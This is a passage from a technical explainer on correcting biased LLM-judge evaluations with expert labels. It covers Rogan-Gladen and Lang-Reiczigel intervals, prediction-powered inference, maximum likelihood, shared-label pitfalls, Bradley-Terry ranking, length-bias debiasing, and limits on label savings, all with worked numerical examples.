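The estimate depends on three measured quantities, and each adds noise. Let n₁ be the number of labelled outputs that the experts call errors and n₀ the number they call good. In large samples:

variance = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/n₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

A random 400 outputs contain about 80 errors and 320 good outputs, so in the example:

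variance = (0.0000105 + 0.000255 + 0.000045) / 0.75² = 0.000552

standard error = √0.000552 = 2.35 points

The 95% interval is about ±4.6 points, compared with ±3.9 from the expert labels alone. Before dividing by 0.75, the standard error is 1.76 points, slightly below the 2.0 from the expert labels. The division increases it by a third, which more than cancels the gain. The corrected estimate uses 400 expert labels but is only as precise as an estimate from about 290 expert labels alone.

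Specificity accounts for 82% of the variance, because most outputs are good and a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to all of them. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when a disease is uncommon. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, works through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate study that compared the rapid test with a laboratory test, the rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections, a sensitivity of 94.1%, and correctly gave a negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected people, a specificity of 96.9%.

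The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which the researchers estimated from only those 32 people. One of the 32 had a false positive. If none had, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been −1.0%. Testing more people in the survey would have reduced the standard error very little. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, warn that estimates for rare diseases can be highly sensitive to uncertainty in the specificity.

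A developer who treated the measured sensitivity and specificity as exact would drop the last two terms of the variance. In the example, the interval would shrink to about ±0.8 points and contain the target in fewer than three out of ten samples.

### The Lang–Reiczigel interval

Even with all three terms, the usual interval can be poor in small samples. If a judge makes no mistakes on 30 good outputs, its estimated specificity is 100% and the formula treats that figure as certain. Lang and Reiczigel published a better interval in 2014. For a 95% interval, the developer does the following:

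1. Add 1.92 flags and 1.92 passes to the judge's verdicts on the N outputs.
2. Add one right and one wrong verdict to the counts for sensitivity, and the same to the counts for specificity.
3. Recompute the estimate and its standard error from the adjusted counts.
4. Shift the estimate slightly, to allow for its dependence on the estimated sensitivity and specificity.
5. Go 1.96 standard errors either way, and cut off anything below 0% or above 100%.

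With the counts above, the interval runs from 16.2% to 25.8%. For the HIV survey it runs from 0% to 8.6%.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on about a million simulated data sets, with prevalence drawn from 0% to 100% and sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 100%. Rogan and Gladen's own interval, and three others that treat the test's error rates as known, contained the true prevalence far too rarely. The Lang–Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian method both had about the right coverage. The Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution for each unknown rate and updates it with the data. Its intervals were very slightly shorter, and it never gives a negative estimate.

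### Applying it to model judges

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimate with the Lang–Reiczigel interval for model judges. They call it a plug-in method because the developer substitutes the measured sensitivity and specificity into the formula. Dividing by an estimate introduces a small bias, but this hardly matters with 400 labels. Their approximation puts the bias at about −0.02 points in the worked example.

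They also consider how many errors and how many good outputs the labelled set should contain. Their rule for the shortest interval is:

n₀/n₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

The developer first labels a small pilot, such as 10 errors and 10 good outputs, to estimate the judge's two error rates, and then divides the remaining labels according to the rule. In the example, the rule gives 296 good outputs and 104 errors, with a standard error of 2.39 points. An equal split would give 2.79, and a random sample, with about 320 good outputs and 80 errors, gives 2.35. The rule does slightly worse than random sampling here because it assumes that the judge is nearly always right and that its raw rate is therefore close to the target rate. This judge's raw rate is 1.5 times the target rate, so the rule assigns too many labels to errors. The exact optimum is about 331 good outputs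 and 69 errors, which is barely better than the random sample.

Choosing the mix of errors and correct outputs is also hard in practice, because nobody knows whether an output is an error until an expert has labelled it. A developer who already has a stock of expert-labelled examples can choose the mix from those. Otherwise, experts have to keep labelling until they have found enough of each kind, and the extra labels cost money.

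Lee and colleagues tested the interval in the same simulation where the raw rate had near-zero coverage. They used 200 labels, half from each class, and a judge with error rates of 10% and 30%. Coverage was close to 95% at all 21 true rates. Their allocation rule gave shorter intervals than the equal split. Both results held for other judges and for 500 labels.

Lee and colleagues then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The target was a model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which people preferred its answer. For each of six older models, GPT-4.1-mini judged the same comparisons, and a random 10% of the human votes were used to correct the win rate estimated from its verdicts on the other 90%. They repeated this with 100 random splits. The raw win rate was biased for all six models, and the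 correction brought the average bias close to zero. Coverage ranged from 95% to 99%, though each figure is uncertain by a few points because it comes from only 100 splits.

However, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is narrow enough to tell a strong model from a weak one but not to separate two similar models. Human votes alone would have been more precise, as a later section explains.

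The same correction works for more than two grades. The developer builds a table showing how often the judge gives each grade to outputs that deserve each grade, and inverts that table as a matrix. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible review scores and a judge that favoured the middle of the scale. On average, the judge gave 312 papers a "weak accept" when 250 deserved one. The correction reduced the count to 265, but the corrected count varied about five times as much between repetitions as the uncorrected one. A six-grade table has 30 separate rates to estimate, so rare grades need many more labels.

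### A direct comparison with prediction-powered inference

Chen and colleagues proved that PPI++ is the most precise of these methods and that the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than plain PPI. This ordering holds for any judge that is better than chance but sometimes wrong.

The gap depends mostly on the denominator. The next table gives standard errors in percentage points for judges of different quality, with a target rate of 20%, 400 expert labels and 20,000 further judge verdicts. Using the labels alone gives a standard error of 2.00 points.

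| Sensitivity | Specificity | Denominator | Rogan–Gladen | Plain PPI | PPI++ with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 1.26 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.75 | 2.35 | 1.83 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.60 | 3.38 | 2.18 | 1.72 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.40 | 5.79 | 2.61 | 1.89 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.20 | 12.4 | 2.95 | 1.97 |

The choice of method makes little difference when the judge is very good. As the judge gets closer to guessing, PPI++ gives the judge's labels less weight and relies more on the expert labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimate can't adjust this way because it relies entirely on the judge's rate and has to magnify whatever signal is left.

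Chen and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with 2,000 outputs, of which experts labelled about 20, 100 or 200. They varied the true rate from 10% to 90% and repeated each setting 1,000 times. When the judge was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. Across all settings, they reported that the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 3 to 15 times as wide, depending on the number of labels. These intervals also contained the true rate more often than the intended 90%, particularly with few labels and a weak judge. With only 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate had considerable bias.

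They also used human votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairings: Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each pairing had between 414 and 494 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and a random 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49, served as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals came out as follows:

| Method | Average width (points) | Coverage |
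|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 | 100% |
| Plain PPI | 35–44 | slightly above 90% |
| PPI++, efficient estimator and maximum likelihood | 27–30 | close to 90% |

An interval 76 points wide has perfect coverage because it includes most of the possible values, but it is almost useless to a developer who wants to know which model people prefer. The raw judge rate's coverage was unreliable. It was nearly perfect for GPT-5.2 on the Gemini 2.5 Pro pairing, where the judge's bias happened to be small, but 0% for both judges on the Qwen pairing.

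These conditions were hard for any correction. The models were closely matched, with true win rates of 45% to 52%, and the judges' sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.14 to 1.46. The denominator was therefore between 0.14 and 0.46, which magnifies noise by a factor of two to seven. Even the best methods gained little from the judges, since 41 to 49 votes alone would give 90% intervals about 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula for a proportion. The comparison shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimate does badly with weak judges and few labels, but its disadvantage would be much smaller with a judge that agrees closely with the experts.

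### Maximum likelihood keeps the information that inversion discards

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is imprecise because the method uses the labelled outputs only to measure the judge. In the example, the experts found errors in 78 of 400 randomly chosen outputs, which is direct evidence about the target rate, but the formula never uses that proportion. Describing the judge by its sensitivity and specificity does not cause the imprecision. Any 0/1 judge has both on a given set of outputs, so the description assumes nothing extra.

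Maximum likelihood does use it. The developer writes down the probability of every count in the data for given values of θ, sensitivity and specificity:

| What happened | Count | Probability for each output |
|---|---|---|
| Experts find an error, judge flags | 69 | θ × sensitivity |
| Experts find an error, judge passes | 9 | θ × (1 − sensitivity) |
| Experts find no error, judge flags | 47 | (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) |
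| Experts find no error, judge passes | 275 | (1 − θ) × specificity |
| No expert label, judge flags | 6,020 | p |
| No expert label, judge passes | 13,980 | 1 − p |

Here p depends on the same three values, through the formula for the raw judge rate. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities, each raised to the power of its count. The estimates that maximize it are a target rate of 20.1%, a sensitivity of 89.0% and a specificity of 84.7%. Tenenbein's calculation for two measuring devices gives the same target rate.

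In large samples, maximum likelihood amounts to averaging two separate estimates of θ, the experts' own error rate and the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Their sampling errors are uncorrelated, so the best average weights each by one over its variance:

1/variance = 1/0.0004 + 1/0.000552 = 2,500 + 1,811

standard error = √(1/4,311) = 1.52 points

This matches the standard error of PPI++ with the best λ, as Chen and colleagues proved it must. The experts' rate gets 58% of the weight and the Rogan–Gladen estimate gets 42%. With a judge that is right 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would get under 3%, so its very large variance would not hurt the combined estimate.

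When the labelled sample is random and the verdicts are 0/1, maximum likelihood and PPI++ are better choices than the Rogan–Gladen estimate because they give narrower intervals from the same data. But the share of errors in the labelled set may not be representative, for example because the developer chose how many errors to include. The Rogan–Gladen estimate then has an advantage because it doesn't use that share, as a later section on mismatched samples explains.

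### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

With a likelihood, the developer can also add outside knowledge about the judge. If the developer knew this judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the standard error would fall from 1.52 to 0.42 points, because the correction to the 20,000 verdicts would no longer rely on noisy estimates of those two rates. But a wrong value causes a bias that more data can't remove. Fixing the specificity at 87% when it is really 85% would make the estimate about 2 points too high.

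*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* analyses this trade-off for fixed values of the two rates. In the example, its formulas show that fixing the specificity lowers the mean squared error only if the chosen value is within about 1.4 points of the truth, even when the sensitivity is exactly right. The 320 or so good outputs in the labelled sample give an estimate of specificity with a standard error of 2.0 points, which isn't reliably close enough. Because errors are a fifth of all outputs, a mistake in the specificity shifts the estimated error rate four times as far as an equal mistake in the sensitivity.

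The method it recommends is therefore less strict. It keeps the likelihood but requires the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate to stay within 75% credible intervals computed from the labelled outputs. These are Bayesian ranges that contain the unknown rate with 75% probability. With the counts above, they allow a sensitivity of about 83% to 92% and a specificity of about 83% to 87%. The ordinary maximum likelihood values lie inside both ranges, so the bounds don't change the estimates in this sample. They matter when the labelled sample is small and fitting a large set of verdicts would push the estimated rates outside the bounds.

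One test estimated how often Alpaca-7B, an older model, gave unsafe answers, with Llama-3.3-70B as judge. The constrained estimate had a mean squared error about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the gain from 10% more labels. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and bounded each group separately reduced the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. In a second test, on a classifier of toxic comments, the constrained estimate reduced the error by up to 9% and the grouped version by up to 23%. The bounds come from the same labels as the rest of the estimate, so they add no new information about the judge. They reduce variance by ruling out extreme values, but add a small bias. The paper states that its theory doesn't cover this reuse of the labels, and its main experiments measure mean squared error rather than the coverage of intervals. PPI++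 and ordinary maximum likelihood are better supported for developers who need a valid interval.

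## Comparing and ranking several models

Developers often want to know which of two models is better, not just how often each one fails. The judge's bias may cancel out of such a comparison, or it may decide the result. The gap between two raw judge rates is:

p_A − p_B = (θ_A − θ_B) + (bias on A − bias on B)

If a judge overestimates two models' accuracy by the same amount, its estimate of the gap between them is still correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which Mistral Large graded two small models on law questions. It put their accuracy at 72.3% and 69.8%, when the true figures were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both estimates were about 39 points too high, so the estimated gap of 2.5 points was close to the true gap of 2.6. But on biology questions, the same judge ranked the wrong model higher.

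If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, it shrinks the gap between their scores (by a quarter in the worked example) but still ranks them correctly. It may rank them incorrectly if its error rates differ between models.

### How a judge can reverse a ranking

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can get a ranking exactly backwards. Suppose the judge answers yes/no questions itself and marks a model wrong whenever their answers differ. Suppose also that the models are strictly better than the judge, so they are right wherever it is right and on some other questions too. On a yes/no question, two wrong answers are the same answer. The judge therefore disagrees with a model only where the model is right and the judge is wrong. Every flag is a false alarm, and better models get more of them. With a judge that is right 80% of the time:

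| Model's true error rate | Share of answers the judge flags |
|---|---|
| 15% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 15% |

They illustrate this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The judge was GPT-4, which was right on 84% of the questions. They created a series of fictitious models, each strictly better than the last, by correcting more and more of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers. In a more realistic test, Llama-3 70B, with 79% accuracy, graded the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. Its grades ranked them in the wrong order, though the order was not fully reversed.

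These models are old, but the argument depends only on how the judge compares with the models it grades. The argument applies less to tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

A judge that agrees with the experts on most outputs can still rank models in the wrong order. If it agrees with them on a share r of outputs, its bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. Without further information, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if they differ by more than 2(1 − r). The judge in the worked example agrees with the experts on 86% of outputs, so the models would have to differ by more than 28 points. To guarantee the correct ranking of models 2 points apart, the judge would need over 99% agreement on both.

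Correcting each model's rate solves the problem. Dorner and colleagues show that, with enough data, the ranking is right if every estimate's bias is less than half the smallest gap between models.

### Sharing one set of expert labels

It is tempting to have experts label one model's outputs and reuse the correction for every other model. Suppose models A and B both have a target rate of 20%. The judge's sensitivity is 90% on both, but its specificity is 85% on A and 95% on B, perhaps because A writes in a style that the judge dislikes. The experts label only A's outputs. On average, the estimates are:

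| | Model A | Model B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Raw judge rate | 30% | 22% | 8 |
| Difference estimator, A's labels for both | 20% | 12% | 8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, A's labels for both | 20% | 9.3% | 10.7 |
| Either method, each model's own labels | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The difference estimator subtracts the same 10 points from both rates, so the false gap remains. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides the gap by 0.75 and makes it larger.

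This error does not show up in the intervals. With 400 expert labels on A and 20,000 verdicts on each model, the shared difference correction gives a gap of 8 points with an interval of about ±0.9. The interval is narrow because the correction and its uncertainty cancel when one model's estimate is subtracted from the other's. If the experts instead label 200 outputs from each model, the estimated gap averages zero, and with the best λ the interval is about ±5.3 points.

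Fiedler shows that when models share labels under PPI++, the weight λ must convert a difference in judge rates between two models into a difference in true rates. This requires λ = 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1.33 in the example instead of 0.56. The estimate is then identical to Rogan–Gladen, so PPI++ loses its advantage with weak judges.

### Two diagnostics for shared labels

Fiedler proposes checking two numbers before trusting a comparison. The first is J, the Rogan–Gladen denominator (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which must not be too small. J is the same whether 1 stands for "correct" or "error". The second is ΔJ, the difference in J between the two models. If the confidence interval for ΔJ excludes zero, the models should not share labels.

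An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In the example, J is 0.75 on A and 0.85 on B. Even with 400 labels on each model, the interval for ΔJ would be about ±0.10, so it would include zero about half the time.

ΔJ can also miss the problem entirely. Fiedler's formula for the bias, written in terms of error rates, is:

bias in B's estimate = [θ_B × (sensitivity on B − sensitivity on A) − (1 − θ_B) × (specificity on B − specificity on A)] / J on A

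Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity on A, and 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity on B. J is 0.75 on both, so ΔJ is zero. But B's estimate is 6.7 points too low, because specificity counts four times as much as sensitivity at a target rate of 20%. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is safer, and Fiedler's reporting checklist includes both.

Checking the diagnostics also requires expert labels for every model, so sharing saves much less labeling than it otherwise would. Sharing makes most sense when a developer has already established that the judge behaves the same way on a set of models and wants to evaluate those models again.

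Fiedler simulated two models whose accuracy differed by 5 points. When ΔJ was fixed at 0.05, the shared Rogan–Gladen interval contained the true gap too rarely, even at moderate J, while PPI++ with labels on each model kept coverage near 95%. When J was 0.3 on the first model and ΔJ was also 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than the raw verdicts.

### A case study with real answers

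The case study used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key replaced expert labels on a random third of the questions. The shared correction used labels for Qwen only, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new one.

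The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as judge and 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Math (true gap +0.3) | Biology (true gap +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
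| PPI++, each model's own labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, and Rogan–Gladen with each model's own labels used twice as many. The pattern was similar with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B.

The diagnostics clearly showed a problem in biology, where J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the interval for the difference was far from zero. In math, J was 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's, and the interval for the difference just included zero. The shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead when the models were practically tied.

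PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma first in biology but overstated its lead, and its interval missed the true gap. Fiedler takes this as evidence that no estimator is trustworthy with such a poor judge. But the study used a single random split of the questions, which can't show whether the error came from bias or chance. With a weak judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, and the overestimate was nearly the same with both judges. Gemma's lead probably happened to be larger on the labelled third than on the rest.

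### Labelling both models' answers to the same prompts

Some prompts are hard for every model. If the experts label answers from models A and B to different prompts, one model may get more of the hard ones by chance. In a paired design, the experts label both models' answers to the same prompts, so a hard prompt lowers both models' scores.

Let D be the expert label on A's answer minus the label on B's answer to the same prompt. Its average is the estimated gap, and:

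Var(D) = Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B) − 2 Cov(Y_A, Y_B)

Suppose two models both fail on the same 12% of prompts, and each fails alone on another 8%, so each has a 20% failure rate. The covariance is 0.12 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.08, so Var(D) is 0.16 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.16. With 400 prompts and 800 labels, the standard error is √(0.16/400), or 2.0 points. If each model were instead labeled on its own separate set of 400 prompts, the standard error would be 2.8 points.

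The judge's verdicts can reduce the standard error further. Let G be the judge's verdict on A's answer minus its verdict on B's. The weighted estimator and its variance formula work as before, with D in place of Y, G in place of F, and n and N counting prompts. If the judge's mistakes on the two answers are unrelated, the squared correlation between D and G is about 0.37 in the example. With 20,000 further prompts, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the interval to ±3.1. Correcting each model separately, with 400 labels each on different prompts, would give ±3.8. The judge's different specificity on A and B doesn't bias the comparison, because the experts have labelled both models' answers.

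### Correcting Bradley–Terry scores

To turn many votes like those on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) into a ranking, statisticians usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a score β_i and assumes:

probability that i beats j = 1/(1 + e^−(β_i − β_j))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a model whose score is 1 higher than its opponent's has about a 73% chance. The fitted scores are those at which each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

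Two models can be compared with the same correction used for a single rate. Suppose the judge prefers A on 65% of 20,000 prompts. On 400 prompts with human votes, the judge prefers A on 64% and people prefer A on 56%. The difference estimator gives A a win rate of 57%, so A's lead in log-odds is ln(0.57/0.43) = 0.28. The judge's verdicts alone would give 0.62.

For several models, the scores are the solution of an equation that sets an average to zero, so prediction-powered inference applies to them too. *AutoEval Done Right* (2025) used it to rank models from Chatbot Arena comparisons. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, extend it to platforms that choose which models to show in light of earlier votes. For any candidate set of scores, the method works like this:

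1. On each prompt without a human vote, have the judge predict the winner for every pair of models. Subtract the win probability implied by the scores, and multiply by a weight λ for that pair.
2. On each prompt with a human vote, do the same calculation with the vote, and subtract the weighted version for the judge.
3. Divide the result of step 2 by the probability with which the platform chose that pair.
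4. Credit each amount to the first model in the pair and debit it from the second, and average. The estimate is the set of scores at which every model's total is zero.

Step 3 matters because platforms show new or closely matched models more often. Real preferences rarely follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so without the weighting, the fitted ranking would depend partly on which pairs the platform showed most often. The separate λ for each pair lets the developer rely on the judge only where it predicts votes well. In synthetic tests, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53%.

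Sargent and colleagues then compute intervals for all the score differences at once, and count one model as better than another only if the interval for their difference excludes zero. If, in a group of ten models, two are clearly better than a given model and five are clearly worse, its rank is between 3 and 5. Such ranges can be very wide. On Arena's math leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

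They also prove that every pair needs human votes. If the chance of showing people a given pair falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimator can converge to that pair's win rate at the usual speed, however many verdicts an imperfect judge supplies.

New models often have no human votes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, estimate these models' scores from the judge's judgments of older models. They model how strongly each judge's judgments depend on differences in human scores and on features such as length and formatting. On Chatbot Arena data, this placed new models more accurately than competing methods. But it relies on the shared-label assumption again, in that the judge's judgments must follow the same pattern for new and old models once those features are accounted for. A judge that favours its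 own model family for reasons unrelated to those features would violate this assumption.

### Removing a length preference without human labels

A common shortcut tries to correct for a judge's bias without human labels. Judges tend to prefer long answers, so developers add a length term to the Bradley–Terry model, fit it to the judge's verdicts, and rank the models by their scores with the length effect removed. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the verdicts alone are not enough to determine how much of the length effect to remove.

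In this model, the judge's preference depends on each answer's quality plus c times its length. Suppose a long answer looks 1 point stronger than a short one. The long answer may be 1 point better and the judge neutral, or the two answers may be equally good and the judge may add a point for length. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so more comparisons can't show which is right. In all 48 sets of real verdicts that Xu and colleagues tested, every value of c fitted equally well.

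Software still returns an answer, because the developer's starting assumptions determine it. The usual assumption is that quality is unrelated to length, so the fit treats any strength that goes with length as bias. The developer can detect position bias without such an assumption by showing the same two answers in both orders, because any change in the verdict must come from the order.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on finding the best few answers. In their own benchmark, they added empty elaboration to answers regardless of quality, so the assumption held. For five cheap judges, the correction raised the share of the top five answers they found by 20 to 32 percentage points. Most frontier judges already found all five answers.

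On real data where longer answers tend to be better, the correction made rankings worse. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, the share of top summaries found fell from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, the share of top answers found fell from 58% to 52%. GPT-4 supplied Nectar's reference ranking, so part of that loss may reflect a GPT-4 bias toward detailed answers. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

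A few trusted labels can show whether to apply the correction. Xu and colleagues apply it only if the corrected ranking agrees with the labels at least as well as the raw one. With ten or more labelled pairs, this rule never applied the correction where length was a real sign of quality. But where the correction would have helped, the rule applied it only 34% of the time with 10 pairs and 59% with 40.

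The other remedy is to write a short and an elaborated version of each answer and have the judge compare them. Both versions have the same content, so its quality cancels out and the verdicts measure c directly. This works only if the elaboration adds nothing of value. If the experts would prefer the longer version too, the method counts a real improvement as bias.

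## Why savings stay below a factor of two when the judge is no better than the model

Each new model needs its own expert labels, so the cost of an evaluation depends on how many of those labels the judge's verdicts can replace. In a 2025 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no better at grading than the model is at its task, the best unbiased correction helps no more than doubling the number of expert labels would. The developer's 400 labels would then be worth at most 800, however many verdicts the developer bought.

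### The proof

This section uses the same setting as the worked example. Expert labels and judge verdicts are both 0/1, and the experts label a random sample. The estimator uses only the labels and verdicts, not the text of the outputs or any prior information about the target rate or the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

The first step is to show that no unbiased estimator has lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator, calculated from how strongly the probability of the data depends on the unknown values. Dorner and colleagues calculated this limit for n outputs with both labels and verdicts and N with verdicts only. It equals the variance of PPI++ with the best λ, so in the example no unbiased method can get the standard error below 1.52 points. Chen and colleagues' efficiency result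 implies the same for large samples. The Cramér–Rao bound holds at any sample size, though a developer who has to estimate λ only comes close to it.

We showed earlier that the sample efficiency factor of PPI++ is at most 1/(1 − ρ²). To bound it by two, we still need to show that ρ² cannot exceed one half.

This step needs the premise about the judge's quality. Call the share of outputs that the experts accept, 1 − θ, the model's score. The premise is that the judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the outputs, but on no larger a share than the model's score. Dorner and colleagues find the largest possible ρ² by calculus, checking each candidate in turn. There is a shorter route:

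1. The judge's disagreements with the experts are missed errors plus false alarms. The model's errors are missed errors plus caught errors. If there are at least as many disagreements as errors, there are at least as many false alarms as caught errors. So at most half of the flagged outputs are errors.
2. At most half of the passed outputs are errors too. Otherwise the judge would be wrong about most passed outputs and at least half of the flagged ones, and its agreement would be below 50%.
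3. In a group with error rate r, the variance of the expert labels is r(1 − r). This is at least r/2 when r is at most one half. Averaged over both groups, the variance that the verdicts leave unexplained is therefore at least θ/2.
4. The total variance of the labels is θ(1 − θ), so:

1 − ρ² ≥ (θ/2) / [θ(1 − θ)] = 1 / [2(1 − θ)]

limiting factor ≤ 2(1 − θ)

When the judge is no better than the model, the limiting savings factor is always below 2. It can get close to 2, but only under unusual conditions. Suppose 1% of outputs are errors, and the judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags an equal number of correct outputs. The judge then agrees with the experts on 99% of outputs, and the limiting savings factor is 1.98.

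### When a judge counts as no better than the model

On yes/no questions that the judge answers itself, its agreement with the experts equals its own accuracy, so the premise is that the judge is no more accurate than the model. If the model is also right wherever the judge is right, as in the reversed ranking of the previous section, the judge is almost useless. Dorner and colleagues show that the savings factor is then at most 1.125. With a judge that is right 80% of the time and a model that is right 90% of the time, the factor is 1.01, so 400 expert labels combined with the judge give an estimate about as precise as 405 expert labels alone.

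In safety evaluations, a judge being no better than the model is a weaker sign of which system is more capable, because the model's score is the share of its outputs that are safe, and even a weak model can score very high. At the rate of harassment violations that OpenAI estimated for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a judge would have to raise fewer than one false alarm per 2,100 outputs for the bound not to apply.

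The judge in the worked example agrees with the experts on 86% of outputs and the model's score is 80%, so the premise fails. The limiting factor is 1.75 anyway. The next table keeps the judge's sensitivity at 90% and its specificity at 85%, and changes the model:

| Target rate | Model's score | Agreement | Share of flags that are real errors | Limiting factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 87% | 80% | 2.20 |
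| 20% | 80% | 86% | 60% | 1.75 |
| 10% | 90% | 85.5% | 40% | 1.41 |
| 5% | 95% | 85.3% | 24% | 1.21 |
| 2% | 98% | 85.1% | 11% | 1.09 |

The judge stops being better than the model at a target rate of about 14%. If a developer keeps the same judge while improving the model, the savings factor falls steadily, with no sudden change at that point.

### Why high agreement proves little

Across the table, agreement falls by less than two points, while the judge goes from more than doubling the effective number of labels to adding almost nothing. Agreement can be high even when the judge is useless. Suppose 5% of outputs are errors and the judge flags 5% of outputs at random. It agrees with the experts whenever both pass an output (0.95 × 0.95) or both flag it (0.05 × 0.05), which is 90.5% of the time. Its raw error rate exactly matches the true rate, but its correlation with the experts is zero,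 so it saves no labels.

A judge with no bias can be worthless because the developer doesn't know the bias is zero and has to estimate it from the expert labels. With this judge, that takes as many labels as estimating the error rate directly. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge exists for any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%.

High agreement isn't necessary for ranking models. In one test, a simulated judge gave the right answer to only 60% of questions and a random wrong answer to the rest. It still ranked the models almost perfectly, because its mistakes did not favour any of them.

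They suggest balanced agreement instead, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The random judge scores 50%, the same as guessing. If J is sensitivity + specificity − 1, as before, then for a judge at least as good as guessing:

4θ(1 − θ)J² ≤ ρ² ≤ J

In the example, this puts ρ² between 0.36 and 0.75, and the actual value is 0.43. In their experiments, ρ² was also closer to the lower limit. In the formula, θ(1 − θ) is small when errors are rare, so even a good J then guarantees little.

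Other agreement measures can also be misleading. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons of two systems using raw judge scores. When the systems do not differ, a valid test reports a difference 5% of the time. On graded scores, the rate of false findings was highest when agreement with humans was high, presumably because a judge with little random noise makes even a small bias look significant. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was a better guide for yes/no verdicts, but even at a κ of 0.81 the rate of false findings was about 37%.

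One of Arawjo's constructed examples compares two versions of a tool that writes feedback for people practising job interviews. The new version is better by 1.5 points out of 25, but its feedback is shorter and the judge rewards length. The judge's raw scores put the new version 0.08 points behind, even though the judge's agreement with human ratings was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correcting the scores with 15 human ratings per version put the new version 1.43 points ahead.

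Arawjo recommends always reporting ρ², aiming for at least 0.4, and not using a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2. The judge in the worked example has a ρ² of 0.43, just above the target, and a κ of 0.63.

### Experiments with the judges of 2024, and newer figures

Dorner and colleagues calculated the limiting factor for real judges on MMLU, using model answers from the same July 2024 leaderboard and the judges' own answers in place of the answer key. The factor exceeded two only when the flagship models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Otherwise it stayed below two, and often well below, even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it was below two even when Palmyra X, the strongest model they tried there, judged Llama 2 7B.

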